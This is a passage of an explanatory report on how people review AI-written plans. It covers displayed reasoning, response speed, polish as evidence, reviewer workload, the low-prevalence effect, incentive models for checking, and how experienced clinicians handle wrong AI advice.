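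This extra agreement reduced the benefit of participants' private knowledge. The third score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with short reasoning and 15.0 points with long reasoning, a loss of about a sixth at most. The loss is modest, but it occurred even though participants had already decided for themselves and knew exactly what the AI lacked. Managers reviewing a plan usually haven't made their own decision first and don't know exactly what the AI lacked.

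Displayed reasoning did not cause this harm in the first 20 rounds, when the AI had the same information as the participants and judged better than they did. It slightly increased agreement with the AI, and Chen, Gao and Liang report a modest gain in accuracy. Displayed reasoning therefore seems to make people follow the AI more in general, which improves their decisions when the AI has enough information and worsens them otherwise. An experiment on proposal screening, covered in the discussion of reviewers' qualifications, tests how written AI rationales affect real reviewing decisions.

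The hiring task was artificial, with three numbers per candidate and a formula for the right answer. A doctor with years of experience may hold on to private knowledge more firmly than an online participant who learned a score's importance from ten examples. The researchers point out that she may also be easier to persuade if the AI argues in the language of her profession.

### Does a fast answer raise or lower trust?

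Fast delivery does not seem to make people trust an LLM's answer more. In some experiments it made the answer seem worse, and where it did increase trust, people were judging numerical predictions rather than text.

We might expect people to distrust fast work, because they often take effort as a sign of quality, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. In the original experiments, by Kruger and colleagues in 2004, people thought more highly of a poem or painting if they believed it had taken longer to make. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated two of these experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, one of the two held up, while the other failed at the first attempt and gave mixed results at the second. The heuristic may be real, but it does not reliably predict how a reviewer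 will react to a plan produced in seconds.

People also judge slowness differently in machines and in humans. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. Participants considered slow predictions from an algorithm less accurate than fast ones and were less willing to rely on them. When the predictions came from a human, they considered the slow ones more accurate. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm, so they gave it no credit for the effort.

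Writing a plan is a different task, and people may not think it is easy for a machine. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use an LLM for tasks such as brainstorming classroom activities or commenting on a career decision. The researchers delayed the start of each answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then appeared at the same pace for everyone.

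People who waited 2 seconds for an answer rated its thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. They also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. About 31% of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. But the delay had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the information, or on how often they asked for more or copied the text.

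A much larger effect appeared on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) took advantage of the site's practice of reusing some answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same question, a random draw decided whether the site reused that answer or the model wrote a new one. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, typically over about 4 seconds, while reused answers appeared in full in about 0.3 seconds.

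The researchers found 265 texts that visitors had voted on in both gradual and instant form. The texts won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when they appeared gradually, but only 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters could also say what was wrong with an answer, and they more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, even though its content was the same.

Part of the penalty may come from the comparison, because a visitor would see a finished text next to one still being written. But visitors also gave instant answers fewer thumbs-up when both answers had appeared at once, so the comparison doesn't explain the whole penalty.

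People may penalize instant answers because they value work they can see. In earlier experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton found that users valued the service more when they watched it search, even if the results were identical. People may also find text easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace, and only skim a block that appears all at once. In that case, the penalty would itself be a fluency effect. The votes can't show which explanation is right.

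Voters disliked text that appeared all at once, but a longer wait did not in itself make them favor an answer. In 324,029 other conversations, both answers appeared gradually, but busy servers made some slower than usual for their length. The slower answers did not win a detectably larger share of votes, and a slow first exchange made visitors less likely to ask a follow-up question.

These findings are only loosely relevant to plan review. Many of the repeated questions on compar:IA were short, such as asking for the capital of France, and a wrong vote had no consequences for the visitor. A reviewer often receives a plan as a finished document from a colleague and may not know whether it took eight seconds or eight days. If she knows it was produced quickly, the experiments with LLMs suggest that she will think it slightly less thoughtful. None of the four studies measured whether speed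 changes the detection rate, so it may.

Speed probably does more harm by adding to the reviewer's workload. People who can produce ten plans in eight seconds may send her many more than she can read carefully.

### Is polish still evidence?

Some reviewers have a rational reason to be impressed by polish. Before LLMs, writing a clear and complete plan took time and knowledge, so people who wrote well had often thought well too. Polish is now evidence of a good plan only to the extent that it is more common among good plans than bad ones.

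Suppose that 70% of the plans a reviewer receives are good. Suppose also that 80% of the good plans are polished, but only 20% of the bad ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a polished plan is good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90$$

Polish raises her confidence from 70% to 90%, and she is right to let it. Now suppose that everyone uses an LLM to write their plans. The share of good plans stays at 70%, but 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones are polished:

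$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{polished}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.665}{0.935} \approx 0.71$$

Polish now raises the chance that a plan is good by only one percentage point. It used to be four times as common in good plans as in bad ones (0.8 / 0.2), and now it is about 1.06 times as common (0.95 / 0.9). A reviewer who still trusts polish as much as she used to will expect about 10 bad plans in every 100 polished ones, when there are about 29. She can make this mistake without deferring to machines, because she is relying on a sign that used to work.

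Lack of polish has also become less informative. In the first case, only 37% of unpolished plans are good, so lack of polish is a clear warning. In the second, 54% of unpolished plans are good, and the reviewer rarely sees them because they make up only 65 of every 1,000 plans.

These numbers are invented, and an LLM might also change the share of good plans. If 97% of plans were good, as the Air Force reported for the best system in DASH-3, a polished plan would have about a 97% chance of being good, whether or not the reviewer considered its polish. The system's record, rather than the prose, would give her good reason to be confident.

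### What AI does to a pitch

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model this problem for people who judge job applicants or entrepreneurs by a written pitch. The quality of the pitch is

$$s = a + e_n + G e_g + \varepsilon$$

where $a$ is the writer's effort, $e_n$ is the writer's expertise and $\varepsilon$ is chance. $G$ is 1 if writers can use AI and 0 if they can't, and $e_g$ is how much the AI improves this writer's pitch. The evaluator sees only $s$ and knows whether AI was available. She wants to estimate $e_n$.

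Her average squared error is $(1 - \rho^2)\sigma_n^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between pitch quality and expertise and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of expertise. The error would be zero if pitch quality and expertise were perfectly correlated, and would rise to $\sigma_n^2$ if they were uncorrelated, because the pitch would then be useless.

What AI does to the error depends on who gains most from it. The covariance $c$ between expertise and the boost from AI measures this: it is positive if experts gain more and negative if non-experts do. To illustrate the model, the researchers set the variances of expertise and chance to 1 and the variance of the boost to 2. Without AI, $\rho^2$ is then 1/2 and the error is 0.5. With AI,

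$$\rho^2 = \frac{(1 + c)^2}{4 + 2c}$$

If the boost is unrelated to expertise ($c = 0$), the error rises to 0.75. If non-experts gain more ($c = -0.5$), their pitches become harder to distinguish from those of experts, and the error rises to about 0.92. But if experts gain much more ($c = 1$), AI makes the pitch more informative, and the error falls to about 0.33, below its level without AI.

To find out which case is closer to reality, the researchers ran experiments in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. The writers produced cover letters for jobs in data science or consulting, or pitches for new businesses in retail or education. Each wrote about one field they had experience in and one they didn't, first on their own and then with the option of using ChatGPT to improve the text. Evaluators with experience in the field each read eight pitches, knowing which had involved ChatGPT,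 and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

Evaluators rated the pitches written with ChatGPT about 4% higher. The pitches also became more alike, as the variance of a score for the sophistication of their language fell by more than half. But evaluators became worse at recognising experts, and *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports a 4% to 9% increase in screening errors. This result depends partly on the measure. The average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The increase is clearer in the logarithm of the squared errors and in how uncertain the evaluators were.

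On average, the evaluators thought a writer had a 45% chance of being an expert, with or without ChatGPT, so better prose did not raise their overall estimate of expertise. They also offered about $2 more per pitch for other evidence, such as a background check. But discounting every polished pitch by the same amount doesn't help evaluators identify which writers are experts. A reviewer who is sceptical of all AI-written plans has the same problem, because she still can't tell which plan is wrong.

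Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts, and evaluators made more errors. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators' estimates became more accurate. The researchers had suspected this in advance. An education entrepreneur with limited English may still know the field's English terms and can use them to get a better pitch out of ChatGPT, whereas someone who lacks both the language and the experience has less to work with. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for the squared errors but not for the evaluators' uncertainty, so the finding needs to be replicated.

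The pitch evaluators wanted to know about the writer, whereas a plan's reviewer wants to know whether the plan will work, and a novice with a good LLM may well submit a sound one. Still, the same reasoning could apply to plans where local knowledge matters. A manager who knows her residents could tell the LLM about the 18 wheelchairs and the four people who need oxygen, and get a plan that provides for them. Someone who had never visited the home might get a plan that reads just as well but mentions neither. The reviewer could then learn something from the details the writer supplied, if she knew the home well enough to recognise them.

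## Why do reviewers check less as AI output grows in volume and reliability?

A reviewer who receives more plans has less time for each one. If most of the plans are sound, she also finds fewer errors per hour of checking, so she has less reason to check. Hiring another reviewer can give her more time for each plan, but errors remain just as rare.

### Less time for each plan

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

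$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find the error. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, that one plan in ten contains an error, and that the reviewer divides an hour equally among her plans.

| Plans in the hour | Minutes per plan | Share of errors caught | Errors missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 10 | 86% | 0.08 |
| **12** | 5 | 63% | 0.44 |
| **24** | 2.5 | 39% | 1.46 |

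When the number of plans quadruples, the reviewer misses about 18 times as many errors, because there are four times as many to find and she is about 4.5 times as likely to miss each one. She could do better by spending more time on the riskiest plans, if she can tell which they are. The formula also assumes that more time always helps, but it may not help her notice a missing element she would never think of. Still, 24 plans an hour is far below the rate of the AI tools in DASH-2, which wrote ten in eight seconds.

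Computer scientists already face a milder version of this problem. A committee of 99 researchers selects the papers for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. It adopted the rules, but STOC's public list still has 1,665 papers.

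That is about 17 papers per committee member, compared with 8 if a committee of the same size had shared 800 papers. The true workload is higher because several people usually read each paper, although outside reviewers do some of the reading.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions, make the papers and their authors' names public, and require a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. ICLR, a machine learning conference whose submissions tripled in a year to 60,000, now also limits each author to 20 papers and newcomers to one.

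Most of these rules reduce the number of papers or discourage careless submission, but they do little to speed up reading. According to the STOC call for papers, the committee has to read only the abstract, the table of contents and the first twelve pages, so reviewers may never see a flaw deep in a long proof. Watching the videos would add about seven hours for a reviewer with 17 papers. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but STOC's video instructions allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee hopes a talk by a human author will reveal more about the author's understanding than polished prose now does.

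Better tools may let reviewers spend less time reading without lowering the quality of review. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, notes that AI can improve the speed and quality of reviewing as well as the papers. STOC lets reviewers use LLMs if they still evaluate the work themselves. Its decisions are due in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether more errors got through. A conference can also reject most submissions, whereas a care home needs some plan before the flood.

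### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may miss errors because they are rare. People are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005 by having people search pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

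The effect also occurs among experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same breast cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 12% of them when cancers were common and 30% when they were as rare as in ordinary screening, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Because the cancers were the same, the higher miss rate can't be explained by the rare ones being harder to see.

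People who rarely find targets tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that false alarms usually fall along with correct detections. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, observed 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

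Knowing that the target matters does not prevent the low-prevalence effect. People have surprisingly little voluntary control over it, the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews remedies that failed to remove it, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they have not yet looked at. An employer who orders reviewers to spend ten minutes on every plan may therefore gain less than the search formula suggests.

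A particular fault can be rare even when faults in general are common. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who often corrects bus timetables may become good at spotting impossible ones and still overlook the first plan in years that omits oxygen.

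These experiments used pictures and targets that the searchers could recognise, whereas someone reviewing a plan reads text and may not know what an error will look like. The closest work involving AI is about people who label images to train it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment that changed how often rare cases appeared among the items on which labellers received feedback. According to the paper, labellers who see the same mix of cases can make the same mistakes, so combining their answers may not cancel them out. But the labellers judged raw images rather than an AI's output.

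A direct test would be to hide the same flawed plan among mostly sound plans for some reviewers and among mostly flawed ones for others. If the effect applies to reading, experiments with many planted errors will overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work. In the experiment on answer length, for example, nearly half of the answers were wrong, and people might miss a larger share of the errors if only 3% were wrong.

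### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, tested whether people make less effort when their AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could compare each decision with a test score. Recruiters received their hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

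He randomly gave the recruiters an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85%, a perfect one or none, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The results come from the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI support | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
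|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| **75% accurate** | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| **85% accurate** | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| **Perfect** | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI took about 11 seconds longer over each application than those with the better AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. It is therefore more accurate to say that the weaker AI slowed people down than that the better AI made them careless, as the paper's title suggests. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between groups.

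The extra time may have helped very little. The gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but that result was borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters lowered accuracy to about 74% by overriding it. These figures imply that the AI was right in about 70% of the cases where a recruiter disagreed with it. On this task, the recruiters would have done better to check less, or at least to override less.

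Collins also doubts that the stated accuracy caused the difference in behaviour. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some". Recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than to the numbers 85 and 75.

In Dell'Acqua's theory, a worker looks into a case herself only when the AI leaves her unsure enough to make the effort worthwhile. If she would accept up to a 10% chance of being wrong to avoid that effort, she looks only when the AI puts the chance that a candidate is good between 10% and 90%. A more accurate AI gives more extreme estimates, so she looks less often and misses some errors that a weaker AI would have led her to find. The theory assumes that she is always right when she looks, but the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time. This helps explain why recruiters'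 interventions did not improve results.

A reviewer of plans can be better placed than these recruiters. The care-home manager knows her residents, and her overrides are more likely to be right when she uses information the AI didn't have.

People also adjust their trust to the errors they have seen, though perhaps not by much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A fivefold rise in the error rate lowered the average bid by only about a fifth, although bids also depended on how well people thought they could instruct the tool.

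The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) had proposed that people judge an AI too much by what humans find easy or hard, so an elementary mistake should alarm them. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who catches the impossible bus timetable might therefore not become much more suspicious of the rest of the plan. But bidding for a tool is different from checking its work, and the experiment did not measure how many errors people caught.

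### How much checking is worthwhile?

Checking less can be the right response to a better AI. In Lijo's model, a worker compares the minutes she spends checking with the minutes a missed error will cost later. Let $p$ be the share of drafts with an error, $c$ the later cost of missing one and $r$ the time needed to repair one she finds. After $V$ minutes of checking, the next minute has a chance of about $p e^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$ of revealing an error, which would save $c - r$ minutes. She should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

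$$V^* = \kappa \ln \frac{p\,(c - r)}{\kappa}$$

If $p$ is below $\kappa/(c - r)$, even the first minute of checking isn't worth it. Lijo's example has $\kappa = 5$, $r = 10$ and $c = 600$, so a missed error wastes ten hours. The worker should stop checking once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. She should check for about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error, and for about 6 minutes if 3% do.

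In both cases where she checks, an error gets past her in 0.85% of drafts. A better AI saves her time, but it doesn't reduce the share of drafts with missed errors until it is so good that she stops checking. Higher stakes justify more checking. If missing an error in an evacuation plan is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, she should spend about 29 minutes on each plan even when only 3% of plans contain an error.

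The danger is misjudging $p$, the share of drafts that contain an error. A worker who thinks 3% of drafts contain an error when 30% do will save about 12 minutes per draft but miss ten times as many errors. Lijo finds that, once those errors are counted, the worker loses 33.5 minutes per draft. If she overestimated the error rate tenfold, she would lose only 7 minutes.

It takes a long time to learn that an AI is safe to leave unchecked. If a manager has carefully checked 20 plans and found nothing wrong, she can rule out only error rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, she would need 352 flawless plans for the same kind of task, and she would have to check them all carefully, because skimming can miss errors.

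Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers that could check nine figures in each AI-written business brief. When told the true error rate, the reviewers checked either everything or almost nothing, instead of gradually checking less as the rate fell. When told a rate ten times too low, they checked seven fewer figures on average and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. The prompts spelled out the stakes, so people with a vaguer idea of them may behave differently.

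### Why paying for correct results stops working

The worker in Lijo's model treats the later harm from a missed error as her own loss. An employee usually doesn't bear that loss, so her employer has to give her some other reason to check, such as pay for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that paying for correct results becomes extremely expensive as AI improves, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

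A simple version needs only a little algebra. The AI errs with probability $p$. A reviewer who makes effort $e$, between 0 and 1, catches a share $e$ of its errors, and the effort costs her $e^2/2$, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. The final result is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, which happens with probability $p(1 - e)$. If she earns $R$ for each correct result, her expected gain is

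$$R\,[1 - p(1 - e)] - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

A little more effort raises her expected pay at the rate $Rp$ and her cost at the rate $e$. She does best where these are equal:

$$e = Rp$$

To get an effort of 0.5, the employer needs $R = 0.5/p$. That is 2.5 if the AI errs 20% of the time and 50 if it errs 1% of the time. In the second case the employer pays an average of 49.75 per task for effort that costs the reviewer 0.125. Nearly all of that payment is for results that the AI would have got right without her.

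Random spot checks don't solve this. If the employer verifies one task in ten and pays only for those, each payment has to be ten times as large to produce the same effort. A lazy reviewer also passes almost every spot check, because the AI is almost always right.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no pay scheme based only on correct results can stop the expected payment from growing as $p$ falls. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$. Other schemes, such as a prize for a perfect month, may slow the growth to the logarithm of $1/p$.

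According to a partly AI-written Knowledge at Wharton summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational employer might respond by delaying use of the better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that reviewers know where to look. For a plan, that could mean concentrating on local facts if the AI often gets them wrong.

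### A bonus for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers deliberately put errors into a small share of tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch, rather than for catching the AI's natural errors. Reviewers don't know in advance which tasks contain the planted errors, so they have to choose one level of effort for all tasks.

Let the employer plant an error in a share $\rho$ of tasks and pay a bonus $b$ for each one caught. The reviewer's expected gain from the bonus, less the cost of her effort, is

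$$\rho b e - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

Her best effort is now $e = \rho b$. With planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the value of $p$. The average bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, while paying for correct results costs 49.75 per task when the AI errs 1% of the time.

Planted errors may also counter the low-prevalence effect. If the AI errs in 1% of tasks and the employer plants errors in 5%, about 6% of the tasks the reviewer checks will contain an error. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was more common and told them afterwards whether one had been there. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

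When students searched for both a T and an O, extra displays containing one of the letters mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking suggested that they looked more readily at shapes resembling the planted letter but did not inspect more of the display. If the same is true of text, planting wrong bus times would help reviewers find wrong bus times but do little to help them notice missing oxygen.

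The bonus for catching planted errors has a similar weakness, since the algebra assumes that effort catches natural errors just as easily. A reviewer who learns to recognise the planted errors could collect every bonus without reading the rest of the plan. Employers also need to remove the planted errors before anyone carries out the plan.

### When workers hand over everything

In the pay model, effort falls gradually as the AI improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a model to show that workers can also change their behaviour suddenly. In this model, a worker can do a task herself or give it to an AI. If she delegates it, she decides how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task whenever she finds an error.

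With the model's default numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own. Success is worth 14 more to her than failure. Suppose that doing the task costs her 2.5. Catching an AI error is then worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 on average, because she must redo the task and may fail. With checking effort $s$, which costs $s$, she catches this share of the AI's errors:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + 2\alpha s}$$

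Here $\alpha$ is her skill at checking. The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of $2\alpha$, so checking pays only if

$$(1 - p_a) \times 8 \times 2\alpha > 1$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the AI is right. The skill she needs rises steeply as the AI improves.

| AI is right | Skill needed for checking to pay | Errors such a worker would catch at full effort |
|---|---|---|
| **65%** | 0.18 | 26% |
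| **80%** | 0.31 | 38% |
| **90%** | 0.63 | 56% |
| **95%** | 1.25 | 71% |

Even a poor checker has reason to review AI output that is 65% reliable. When reliability reaches 95%, a reviewer who would catch only half the errors at full effort does best, by her own estimate, to accept everything unread, and she can reach that decision without any bias or false belief.

The sudden change comes when the reviewer decides whether to do the task herself. If the AI is right 57% of the time, a weak checker with a skill of 0.1 is slightly better off doing the work, and she succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI is right 58% of the time, the effort she saves by delegating is worth slightly more than the successes she loses, so she hands over the whole task and checks nothing. The one-point improvement in the AI therefore lowers her success rate by 17 points, from 75% to 58%.

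The reviewer's employer loses more from a failure than she does. In Huang and colleagues' default setting, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the employer and 14 to her, and the employer gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it.

As the AI improves further, the success rate rises again, even though workers check less. A worker with a skill of 1 catches about 58% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time, 21% at 90% and none at 95%. Her overall success rate rises from about 80% to 92% and then 95%. An employer who measures only effort could therefore wrongly conclude that results are getting worse.

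### What the models leave out

All of these models assume that a given amount of effort catches the same share of errors however rare they are. The low-prevalence effect suggests that even a well-paid reviewer who tries hard may catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. The models also don't cover how reviewers behave when they don't know the AI's error rate and have to guess it from plans whose outcomes they may never see.

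The models also omit professional duty. A nurse or an engineer may check a plan because she cares about the people it affects, but this motive weakens as the AI's error rate $p$ falls, just as the pay incentive does. In the pay model, suppose that she receives no bonus and that a missed error troubles her as much as losing 20 would. Her best effort is then $20p$, capped at 1. Her effort is at its maximum when the AI errs 20% of the time, but falls to 0.2 when it errs 1% of the time.

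Reviewers who feel a duty to check won't necessarily check less as AI becomes more reliable. An engineer who would be ashamed to sign a plan she hadn't read feels that way whether the AI errs often or almost never. The Wharton summary asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may well be true, but neither the pay model nor the recruiter experiment tested it.

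Liability could change the pay result most, because Yin and colleagues assume that pay can never be negative. If a reviewer instead receives a fixed fee and loses $L$ for every error she misses, her best effort is $Lp$. The employer still needs $L = 50$ to get an effort of 0.5 when the AI errs 1% of the time, but the reviewer rarely has to pay it. Her expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, and a fee of 0.375 covers that and her effort. The employer's expected cost for the same effort stays constant however reliable the AI becomes.

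However, the required penalty keeps growing as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI errs once in 10,000 tasks, the penalty has to be 5,000, which may be more than the reviewer could pay. It must be larger still if most missed errors never come to light or nobody can trace them to the person who approved the plan. A reviewer facing such a penalty might also refuse to approve sound plans, which the pay model leaves out because it has no false alarms.

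## Does professional experience protect a reviewer?

An experienced reviewer should find errors more easily, because she knows what a good plan contains and has seen bad ones fail. In experiments with doctors, the more experienced ones were better at resisting wrong AI output, though many still followed it. In an experiment with teachers, years in the job made no detectable difference. Most of these studies deal with diagnoses, marks or short messages, so they are better evidence of how experts treat a single AI answer than of how they review a long plan.

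### When the AI's advice is wrong

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, showing them a suggested grade that was said to come from an AI. Dratsch's team had in fact chosen the suggested grades and made them wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Sánchez (2026) describes the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The table shows the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly.

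| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a hospital that checked its staff's accuracy only on those cases could hardly tell its experts from its beginners.

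The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% partly reflects the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. Wrong AI recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

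Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found much stronger protection, and in a less experienced group. They tested 20 radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

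Each resident read 15 invented breast cases, which an LLM had written and two radiologists had checked. Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers made a sound and a misleading version of each estimate and gave each version to different residents to compare their answers to the same case.

The early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For the advanced residents the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The gap was widest for cancers, where a falsely reassuring estimate cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents also recognised the bad estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

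Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why fourth-year residents could ignore bad advice when very experienced radiologists could not. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret an image, while the residents read a text that already described what the images showed, so anyone who knew how to manage those findings had most of the answer. The misleading estimates also differed from the sound ones by a median of 41 percentage points, and about half of all the estimates were misleading, which gave the residents good reason for suspicion.

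Deference may not explain all of the early-stage residents' errors. Even when the AI's estimate was sound, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right category. They had less knowledge of their own to check the AI's estimates against.

The pathologists who estimated tumour cells for Rosbach and colleagues fall somewhere between these two groups. The researchers scored reliance on the AI from 0 to 1 and sorted people into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Average reliance was 0.51, and it fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience, so this result mostly compares established pathologists with one another.

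Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident in the estimates they made with it relied on it more. If the same holds for plans, a manager's confidence after reading an AI's plan is a poor sign that she has checked it.

Rosbach and colleagues also put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgment 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The overturned judgments were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, although with so few cases the difference could be chance. The researchers also point out that a countdown is a different kind of pressure from a pile of waiting cases.

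The experts' 7% rate of overturned judgments is 38 out of all 560 judgments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right. The rate must have been higher where the AI was wrong and the expert had started out right. Good advice from the AI corrected only 29 wrong judgments. So the AI spoiled more judgments than it corrected about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for DNA sequencing, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

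The skill that comes with experience may also fade if the AI does the work. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found such growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. One study of this design can't rule out other causes, but it raises the possibility that a planner who only approves AI-written plans will slowly lose the knowledge that made her a good reviewer.

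### The same mark from a colleague and from an AI

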